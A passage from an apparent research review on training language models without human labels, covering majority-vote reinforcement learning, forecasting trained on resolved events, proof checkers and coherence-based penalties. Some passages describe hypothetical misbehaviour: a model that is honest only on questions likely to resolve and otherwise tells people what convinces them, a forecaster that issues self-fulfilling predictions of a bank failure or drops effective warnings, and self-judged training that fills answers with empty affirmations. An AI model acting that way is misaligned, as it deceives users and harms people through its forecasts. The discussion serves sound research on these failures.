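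Canavan and colleagues also tried ensembles, which combine 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some track truth. One version adds probes one at a time and reverses any that disagree with the current ensemble on more than half the examples. This helps if the probes make different mistakes, but if most probes follow the same salient feature, the ensemble will follow it too.

Another version weights each probe in proportion to exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), where AUROC measures its performance on the easy task, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts 20 times as much as one with 0.6. A different approach trains a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. These combinations sometimes did better than the methods they combined, and ensembles of principal components avoided the political trap, but no combination did well on all three challenges.

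### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning can reward a model throughout training for agreeing with itself. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn 1 point and the rest earn 0. The labels change as the model changes.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on each benchmark's questions, without the answers. One 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 problems. It also became more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

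On AIME, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at first, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the true answer is 42, but only 10% of the samples give it, while 17% give 36 and the rest are scattered among other answers. The majority answer is 36, so training wrongly rewards the 36s and gives the 42s nothing. The remaining 73% are also wrong, and they correctly earn nothing. Zuo and colleagues call these correct zeros "lucky hits".

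Lucky hits explain why most rewards are correct, but not why accuracy improves, since training on this problem still makes 36 more likely. Lucky hits also depend on having many possible answers, because on a yes-or-no question a wrong majority makes every reward wrong.

Some of the gain probably comes from learning the format or from the choice of model. In one experiment, solutions to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624. Earlier research found that some Qwen models, the family with the largest gains, improve even with random rewards. Llama 3.1 8B also improved under TTRL, but by less, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

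### How self-agreement turns into confident error

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why rewards of this kind can't correct a model's first preference on their own. The optimum is a special case of the earlier formula for RLHF, with a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. If training reached this optimum in every round, each round would give

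new odds of the majority answer = old odds · e^(1/c),

where c is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the model that started the round, which is 1/β in the earlier formula. With c = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that the probability still approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same and each step makes it more likely. In the running case, self-agreement training moves an imitator's chance of being right from 70% towards 100% on scattered-error questions and from 20% towards 0% on shared-error questions. The result is like sampling at a very low temperature, except that it is permanent and the model's original doubt disappears.

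In one test, researchers trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, using its confidence in its own solutions as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

Training on about 17,000 problems with majority voting at first raised accuracy as fast as training with correct answers, but accuracy then fell while the reward continued to rise. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewards based on confidence failed in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution produced very short solutions, because each extra token lowers that probability, and rewarding low uncertainty per token produced repetition.

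*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, where the model judges its own solutions, had a similar result. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three other models as judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

He et al. found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to the parameters that problems share. Training on each problem pushes the model towards that problem's majority answer, but it also affects shared tendencies, such as a preference for a particular number. If one answer gains a slight advantage across many uncertain problems, it wins more votes, and training strengthens the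 advantage.

In Ding's model, each of N problems gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared tendency gets a signal from all of them. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, which gives the shared tendency more time to take over. In simulations, collapse occurs when λ²NG exceeds about 2.6, where λ is the strength of the shared tendency and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If the model initially favors one of two answers by 62% to 38%, G is about 0.51. The threshold is then about 500 problems for λ = 0.1, and halving λ would raise it to about 2,000.

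Ding also trained a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, predictions based on the untrained network underestimated how often the transformer would collapse.

### Why these failures stay silent

More samples don't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this error from bad luck in sampling. If each of m answers to a yes-or-no question is right with probability ρ, the chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's true preference is at most

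exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

With 33 samples, the majority is wrong at most 7.1% of the time when ρ = 0.7 and at least 99.7% of the time when ρ = 0.2. The vote is also more lopsided in the second case, so it looks more reliable. Wang and colleagues try to reduce only the sampling error because their method cannot detect a wrong majority without outside information. *What If Consensus Lies?* has a similar limit. It accepts a majority answer as a label only under strict agreement, which excludes weak majorities but not a widely shared mistake.

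Developers can notice some collapses without labels, for example when a model gives the same answer to every problem or repeats itself. A model that has settled on a separate misconception for each question is much harder to detect. Like a model that has settled on the truth, it gives varied and consistent answers, gets close to the maximum reward, and produces labels that predict one another well.

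Even the methods for studying such failures often depend on correct answers. He et al. propose counting the training steps before fewer than 1% of a model's rewards are correct. They say this needs no ground truth, but they define a correct reward by comparison with the true answer. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that training became stable when the researchers removed the wrong majority labels, which required knowing the correct ones.

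A developer could test a method on questions with known answers, but Canavan and colleagues warn that success there may not carry over to the intended use. Their example is detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Developers would have no labeled cases to test on, and the first sign of failure could be a catastrophe.

Checks that don't depend on the model's own votes can reveal some of these errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular false answer gains votes from round to round, and adds an external tool that checks answers before the vote decides the reward. The result of a calculation doesn't depend on how many samples agree, so it can overturn a false majority.

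## Scoring predictions against outcomes and proofs

Later events and machine-checked proofs don't depend on how many people agree, so developers can use them to score a model's answers. If most people expect a bill to fail but a model gives it an 80% chance of passing, the model earns a good score if the bill passes. When a question is settled this way, training can reward a model for correcting an error that all its sources share.

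### Paying for an improvement on the crowd

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price of a contract serves as the crowd's probability. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, designed a version that pays people for improving that probability. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. Once the outcome is known, they receive the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast they replaced. With the logarithmic score, this comes to

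payment = b · log(r_new / r_old),

where r_new and r_old are the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to what actually happened, and b sets the size of the stakes.

Suppose the market price of an event is 0.6, its true chance is 0.8, and b is 1. Moving the price to 0.8 earns log(0.8/0.6), or 0.288, if the event happens, and log(0.2/0.4), or −0.693, if it doesn't. The expected payment is 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.0915 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. No other price has a higher expected payment. Leaving the price at 0.6 earns nothing, and moving it to 0.99 loses 0.337 on average. If the true chance had been 0.6, moving the price to 0.8 would have lost 0.105 on average.

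The rule gives no reward for repeating the crowd's belief, and it rewards corrections most where the crowd is furthest from the truth. In the running case, suppose the price of the true answer to a shared-error question is 20%, because only 20% of sources give that answer. Someone who knows better and raises the price to 90% scores log(0.9/0.2), or 1.50 nats, once the true answer is known.

Subtracting the old score doesn't change which forecast is best, since the old forecast is fixed, but it does limit the sponsor's cost. Each person's score is subtracted from the next person's, so the total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts. A sponsor who opens a yes-or-no market at 50% can lose at most b · log 2, or about 0.69b, however many people take part.

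Ordinary betting markets are hard to beat. Hanson cites evidence that the Iowa Electronic Markets were more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons, and that markets at Hewlett-Packard Labs beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight. A market price pools traders' judgments, so a model that reliably improves on it passes the second bar.

### Turning past events into training questions

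A language model is trained only on text written before a cutoff date. Developers can therefore ask it to forecast events that have happened since then and score its forecasts immediately.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they chose a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

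In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made their questions from news articles. One language model read about 248,000 articles and wrote up to three questions for each, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model discarded questions that the article didn't clearly answer, picked the best one from each article and rewrote any wording that revealed the answer. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained. Open-ended questions like these give a cleaner signal than yes-or-no questions, which poor reasoning often gets right by luck.

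The answers come from journalists rather than labelers, so a model trained on them learns to predict what the news will report. That is nearly the same as predicting the truth when the question is who became prime minister, but it may not be when the question is who caused an explosion.

The main technical danger is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer. When they trained a model on unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to rely on leaked answers. Search engines also leak later information, because publishers update old articles and later events affect the ranking of results. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and withheld everything from the last month before a question resolved.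 In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) gave some models a tool for reading Wikipedia's revisions.

The way questions are selected can also reveal their answers. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve by 2025 only if the event has happened or become impossible. A collection of resolved questions would therefore contain too many that resolved early as yes. Turtel and colleagues tested their model only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

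These precautions reduce leakage but can't rule it out. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives leakage as a reason to distrust papers that use past questions to claim that AI has beaten the best human forecasters.

### From outcome to reward

The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability p. Its reward is −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that training was more stable with the Brier score. This is probably because the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so one bad forecast can't dominate. The logarithmic penalty is 6.9 when an event happens after the model gave it a 0.1% chance.

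A common method for training on these rewards, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The standard version divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues found that this division encourages overconfidence, even though the underlying score is proper.

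Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model gives two forecasts, 90% and 100%.

| | Event happens (90%) | Event doesn't happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the 100% forecast minus reward of the 90% forecast | +0.01 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Training signal for the 100% forecast after the division | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

With two forecasts, the division makes every difference between their scores the same size. The large but rare penalty for false certainty then counts no more than the small, frequent gain from being more confident when right, so training pushes the model towards 100%. In the experiments, standard GRPO without other safeguards put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Turtel and colleagues also showed the model each question only once, because it began to memorize outcomes on a second pass. They penalized answers that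 drifted into gibberish as well.

For open-ended questions, Chandak and colleagues had the model give an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. The Brier part of the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If q matches the actual chance of being right, the expected reward is q². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.01, slightly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with q = 0. A model trained on the Brier reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

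Adding one point for every right answer raises the value of that guess to 0.11 without changing the best q to report. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and was more accurate. Rewarding only right answers produced badly calibrated forecasts.

### What outcome training has achieved

Turtel and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter model on 1,265 Polymarket questions. The table gives the average squared error and the calibration gap, and lower is better for both. Always answering 50% would give an average squared error of 0.25.

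| Forecaster | Squared error | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| o1, a much larger reasoning model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap in squared error between the original model and the market. In a simulation that placed a one-share bet on every question, the trained model made a $52 profit on $433 staked. But a forecaster can profit without being more accurate than the market. Suppose an event has a 55% chance, the market price is 50 cents and the model predicts 70%. The model is less accurate than the market, but buying at 51 cents, to allow for fees, still earns 4 cents on average. Under Hanson's rule, a forecaster who moved the price from 50% to 70% would lose 0.045 nats on average. The untrained model also profited, so some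 of the gains may have come from leakage or out-of-date prices.

Chandak and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model fifteen times its size, on 302 questions from news outlets not used to train the smaller model. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. When the model had research notes and forecasting tools, training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That was slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Without the notes and tools, the gain was 3 points.

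In those experiments, researchers or their software chose the evidence before training began. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search for evidence during training, so the reward also shaped how it searched. After training on about 2,100 questions, the model made 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8, and its calibration gap fell from 0.185 to 0.128. When no model could see the market price, the trained model had a squared error of 0.254, slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Three other commercial models had larger errors than either.

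That is a weak result, because answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250 and beaten all of them. The questions were hard, since the researchers removed any with a market price below 10% or above 90%, but the market price still scored 0.189. When the models could see the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat it. The study provides stronger evidence that training improves calibration and research habits than that it produces an accurate forecaster.

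### AI forecasters against people and markets in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a test called ForecastBench. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) still found superforecasters ahead of every model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked came from the company Cassi AI.

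Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares improving systems with a fixed set of forecasts that the superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same limitation.

Direct competitions also suggest near parity. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too small a margin to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin had been 20.03 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. Pooling more bots made the forecasts worse, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in late August a bot led another tournament, the Summer Metaculus Cup, and AI systems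 held five of the top ten places.

It is much less clear whether any of these systems beats a market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on questions that come from prediction platforms. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found that 442 were significantly worse. The comparison was somewhat harsh because it used a price ten days newer than the one forecasters saw. Even so, the benchmark's own baseline models would have scored higher by copying the older price.

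Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did better than the market, but neither result was significant after correction for the number of forecasters tested. Small advantages take many questions to detect, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Suppose a forecaster knows that each event in a series has an 80% chance. If the market price is always 60%, the forecaster's average advantage in squared error takes about 64 questions to reach two standard errors. If the price is always 75%, it takes about 1,024.

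Some companies claim much larger successes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but people who lost money have less reason to talk about it, so such stories don't show how well AI forecasters usually do.

These results also don't directly measure the effect of outcome training. Many leading systems are general-purpose models with software that organizes their research, and Mantic's system beat most professional forecasters in a fall 2025 tournament before the company had fine-tuned a model for forecasting. The experiments that compare the same model before and after training are better evidence of what the objective adds.

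### Proofs and programs as immediate outcomes

In mathematics and programming, outcomes can be available within seconds. Developers already train models on whether a program passes its unit tests or a solution reaches the right number. These checks rely on people to different degrees. Someone usually had to work out the right number first, so it is an ordinary label. A unit test runs the program, but it finds only the errors its author thought to test for.

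A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It needs no answer key and accepts a valid proof even if every mathematician expected the claim to be false, so human beliefs don't limit which proofs a model can be rewarded for. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

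With a checker, a model can also learn from correct answers it rarely produces. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000. A majority vote would almost never choose that proof, but a checker has a 99.3% chance of accepting at least one proof in 5,000 attempts. Training can then make the successful approach more common. If every attempt fails, all attempts receive the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. Failure is also only weak evidence that the claim is false, because a true statement may have a proof that the model didn't find.

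In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results on open problems from an internal model, along with proofs formalized in Lean. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. These problems had no known answers to use as labels. Where Lean has checked a proof, a reader can accept the result without having to trust the model's output or a mathematician's judgment.

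A test by First Proof (2026) is less direct evidence, because its ten research problems already had human solutions and experts graded the answers. The best system solved nine of the ten problems. First Proof gave wrong answers negative scores so that a system would do better to leave a problem blank than to bluff.

None of this establishes how the models learned mathematics. OpenAI calls its system an "internal frontier model", which doesn't identify a training objective. Proof-checker rewards may have played a large part, or the model may have learned mostly from human writing and numerical answers, with Lean used only to check the finished proofs. The evidence that rewards of this general kind work is stronger for other models. Afifi and colleagues name DeepSeek-R1 as the most prominent model whose reasoning developed through training on verifiable answers. The autumn results do show that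 a model's claims can be checked even when they go beyond what anyone knew.

### Questions that no outcome settles

Many important questions never resolve. No future event will reveal whether a war would have happened under a different president, or whether a past policy was fair. Even a conditional forecast, such as how the economy will do if a particular party wins the next election, can be scored only if that party wins.

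Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell people what they want to know, which is whether the condition causes the outcome. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a bad economy can help the opposition win and then continue after the election. A forecaster would be right to predict a bad economy if the opposition wins, even if its policies would do no harm. Researchers at the institute behind ForecastBench are studying this problem with a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. About a year earlier, they had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones.

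Other questions resolve too slowly to be useful. Afifi and colleagues used forecasts made 7 to 90 days before an event. Training on past events avoids the wait, but it can't supply a reward for a forecast about 2050. Questions about past events also go out of date, since a newer model may have learned the outcomes from its training data. *FutureWorld (2026)* describes an environment for training agents on live questions, which avoids most leakage but brings back the delay. *OpenForecaster* puts the wait for a useful signal at weeks or more.

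There is some evidence that training a model on questions with outcomes also improves it on other questions. After forecasting training, Chandak and colleagues' model was better calibrated on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting. But training only on open-ended forecasting questions didn't improve its answers to yes-or-no ones, so transfer can fail even between two kinds of forecast. All of these tests had known answers, so they don't show whether the model would also become more truthful on questions without them.

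The problem of the two reporters returns on questions without answers. One model might give its best estimate on every question, while another might do so only when an outcome is likely to arrive and otherwise say what people would find convincing. Both would get the same reward throughout training. Developers could test models on resolvable questions whose answers were withheld from training, but a model that can recognize resolvable questions would still pass.

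Good performance on one subject may not carry over to another either. Alexander reports that human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress. One failure Alexander cites is their forecast in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. One surprise is weak evidence against a 5% forecast, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters share a bias. Outcomes can expose such a bias, but only after people have relied on the forecasts.

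### Forecasts that change what they predict

Scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but a published forecast sometimes does. If a trusted model publicly predicts that a bank is likely to fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

Suppose the chance of failure is 0.2 + 0.75p, where p is the forecast that customers see. Only a forecast of 80% matches the chance of failure it produces.

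| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The model gets its best expected score by announcing that the bank is certain to fail, because the announcement makes the outcome easier to predict. The announcement also makes the bank much more likely to fail than a reassuring forecast would. The scoring rule doesn't account for this harm, and it no longer rewards calibration, since the 80% forecast is calibrated but scores worse than the 100% one.

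A prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes. A warning about an epidemic may lead people to take precautions that prevent the epidemic, so an accurate warning looks like a mistake afterwards. A model trained on that outcome could learn to stop giving warnings that work.

Training on past events gives a model no incentive to influence outcomes through its forecasts, because the forecasts can't change what has already happened. The incentive appears when developers publish forecasts and later train the model on how the events turned out. Developers can avoid it by scoring only forecasts that nobody saw before the outcome, but those may be the least useful ones. Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep a model from gaining anything through the effects of its answers.

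## Penalising beliefs that a bettor could exploit

When no outcome will settle a question, developers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and its negation a 50% chance. If it treats these probabilities as fair prices, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is false. The two tickets cost $1.10 and pay $1 in total, so a bettor who sells both to the model gains $0.10 whether or not the claim is true. If the probabilities added up to less than 100%, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

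A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and Dutch book arguments go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Probabilities allow a Dutch book exactly when they are incoherent, meaning that they break the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that people with incoherent beliefs can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and that they would be sure to gain if the other bettor took the opposite side. A language model usually isn't betting, so the possible loss matters mainly as a measure of how badly its answers contradict one another.

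### What removing a contradiction gains

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of total stakes. In the example, the bettor is guaranteed $0.10 on total stakes of $2, so the measure is 0.05. This equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, which here is lowering each by 5 percentage points, to 55% and 45%. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using a similar measure as a training penalty.

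Moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones also makes them more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older theorem to show that this lowers the total squared error by at least the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities.

| Probabilities of the claim and its negation | Total squared error if the claim is true | If it is false |
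|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The gain is only 0.005 because small changes become tiny when squared. It is the same in both columns, since the correction contains no information about whether the claim is true. If the claim is true, the model's answer about the claim gets worse, falling from 60% to 55%, but its better answer about the negation makes up for it.

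### A market in mathematical claims

The standard set by the Dutch book argument is too strict for mathematics. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a coherent reasoner would have to be certain of all of them, including those nobody has proved. A reasoner who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7, but a bettor who has calculated the digit can exploit that belief. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) therefore requires only that no efficient program can exploit a reasoner's beliefs without limit.

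They describe the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market:

- Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true.
- A slow process of deduction, such as a growing database of machine-checked proofs, reveals theorems over time.
- Traders are programs that read the prices so far and place orders. The time a trader takes on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

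To value a trader's shares, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labeling statements true or false that doesn't contradict what the process has proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed a fixed limit under any of these labelings while its possible gains grow without bound. Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs $0.50, and the process proves the statement on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day can never lose more than $5, and after day 10 it gains $0.50 every day.

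A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists by giving an algorithm that constructs it. The algorithm lists all efficient traders, caps their losses, and combines them into a single trader, giving less weight to those later in the list. On day n it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the total gain never reaches $1. If any one trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

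Such prices exist because traders' orders have to change gradually as prices change. Otherwise a statement such as "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, where it is false.

Most of the theorems about logical inductors describe a trader that would profit if the theorem were false:

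- **Prices settle.** If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- **The settled prices are coherent.** Every theorem ends up at $1, every disproved statement at $0, and undecidable statements at prices that obey the laws of probability.
- **Prices can anticipate proofs.** Suppose a program can quickly write out a list of theorems that take far longer to prove. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however late its proof arrives.
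- **Unpredictable patterns get the right frequency.** If no efficient method can predict remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

For example, a logical inductor can anticipate proofs about a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, even if nobody can prove this in general. For large enough n, it expects one of these outputs for input n by day n, long before anyone could finish running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough earlier ones.

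Without human labels, a logical inductor can correct an error that every mathematician shares. If mathematicians all expect a certain kind of statement to be false, a trader that buys those statements profits when they are proved, and the prices of similar statements rise.

### Why logical induction is not a training method

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds prices by brute-force search and cannot concentrate on the questions that matter. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so a price can stay badly wrong for any finite length of time. No program can calculate how long to wait before a price is reliable. If one could, a program could determine whether any given statement is provable by waiting that long and checking the price, and mathematicians have shown that no program can do this for every statement.

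Bets on some mathematical claims can also never be settled. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers claims that no finite check can prove or refute. For example, "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it is true within any finite range because every such range has a largest number. A market that paid traders according to finite checks would reward them for believing this false claim.

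### Arbitrage checks on forecasters

A developer can use the same idea on a smaller scale by asking a model a few related questions and comparing its answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote ten such checks for forecasts. They treat the forecasts as prices in Hanson's market and calculate the profit a trader could guarantee by correcting them. If a model gives a claim probability a and its negation probability b, the profit is

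V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For probabilities of 60% and 50%, V is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for failing a check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also have a sum 10 points away from 100%, but V is about 0.057 because the logarithmic score penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

They tested eight models from 2024, with and without written reasoning, on questions from forecasting platforms and questions generated from news articles. The reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half the pairs in each set. The table shows how strongly the forecasters' violations correlated with their average squared error once the answers were known. A correlation of 1 would mean that error rose in exact proportion to violations.

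| Check | Requirement | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability when the question is reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was the best guide to accuracy, perhaps because it is hard to pass without knowing how events are related. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional one, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The combined score predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general knowledge test, whose error rate had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with squared error on the same two sets. Much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy probably exists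 because better models do better on both.

Correcting the inconsistencies is a more direct test of whether consistency improves forecasts. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions, then replaced its forecasts with the prices that the trader would have set. This made the model more consistent on the checks used to correct it, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. They tried only a few versions because the method needs many queries. The result is consistent with Dragonevskiy's theorem, which guarantees a lower total squared error over the whole group of related questions, because the experiment kept only the corrected answer to the original question, which can get worse.

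Andrews and Sarkar found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy when they asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns. The profit a bettor could guarantee against a model ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per dollar staked, about a hundredfold difference, while the average squared error ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures still ranked the models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold.

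Training on outcomes can make a model more consistent even if the training doesn't penalise inconsistency. After Chandak and colleagues trained their forecasting model on news events, its arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, although its answers to questions and their negations became less consistent.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy argues that training a model to predict text can give it beliefs that a bettor could exploit. Suppose half of all writers assert a claim and half deny it, and a writer's style identifies their side 80% of the time. The best text predictor then gives the claim a probability of 80% after a prompt in one style and 20% after a prompt in the other. A bettor can buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for $0.20, sell the same bet back for $0.80, and gain $0.60 whether or not the claim is true. More training text doesn't solve this, because the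 model already predicts correctly what each writer will say.

A penalty on the bettor's profit would push the model to give the same probability in both styles. But the model would avoid the penalty whether it gave 5%, 50% or 95% in both styles, so the penalty provides no evidence about which group of writers is right.

In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, training against a bettor cut the profit available from negations by a factor of about 100, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term prevented this without reducing accuracy on the task. In Dragonevskiy's proposed design, calibration comes from further bets on claims with verifiable answers, so the method still needs some ground truth. The 7-billion-parameter model also became almost completely certain of most of its answers, which made it look more coherent than it was. Training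 did not reduce the number of false claims the models made.

Checking every combination of claims would take far too long because the general problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Dragonevskiy therefore limits the bettor to small groups of related claims. A model can pass all these checks and still contradict itself across a larger group.

### Beliefs that predict their own revision

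Coherence also restricts how beliefs should change over time. If a forecaster expects to give an event a 70% chance tomorrow, they should already give it 70% today. New evidence may raise or lower the figure, but the possible changes should average zero. This is the martingale property, and a forecaster who violates it can be offered bets at different times that together guarantee a loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the maximum guaranteed loss as D/(1 + D) of initial wealth, where D is the largest gap, across all events, between today's probability and the one expected after updating. A gap of 10 percentage points allows a guaranteed loss of up to 9.1%.

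He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test models' reasoning without knowing the right answers. A separate model read each stage of the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported a claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line through many examples:

change in belief = M · starting belief + constant + error.

The slope M, called the martingale score, should be about zero because the starting belief shouldn't predict how the belief changes. A positive score means that the model's beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

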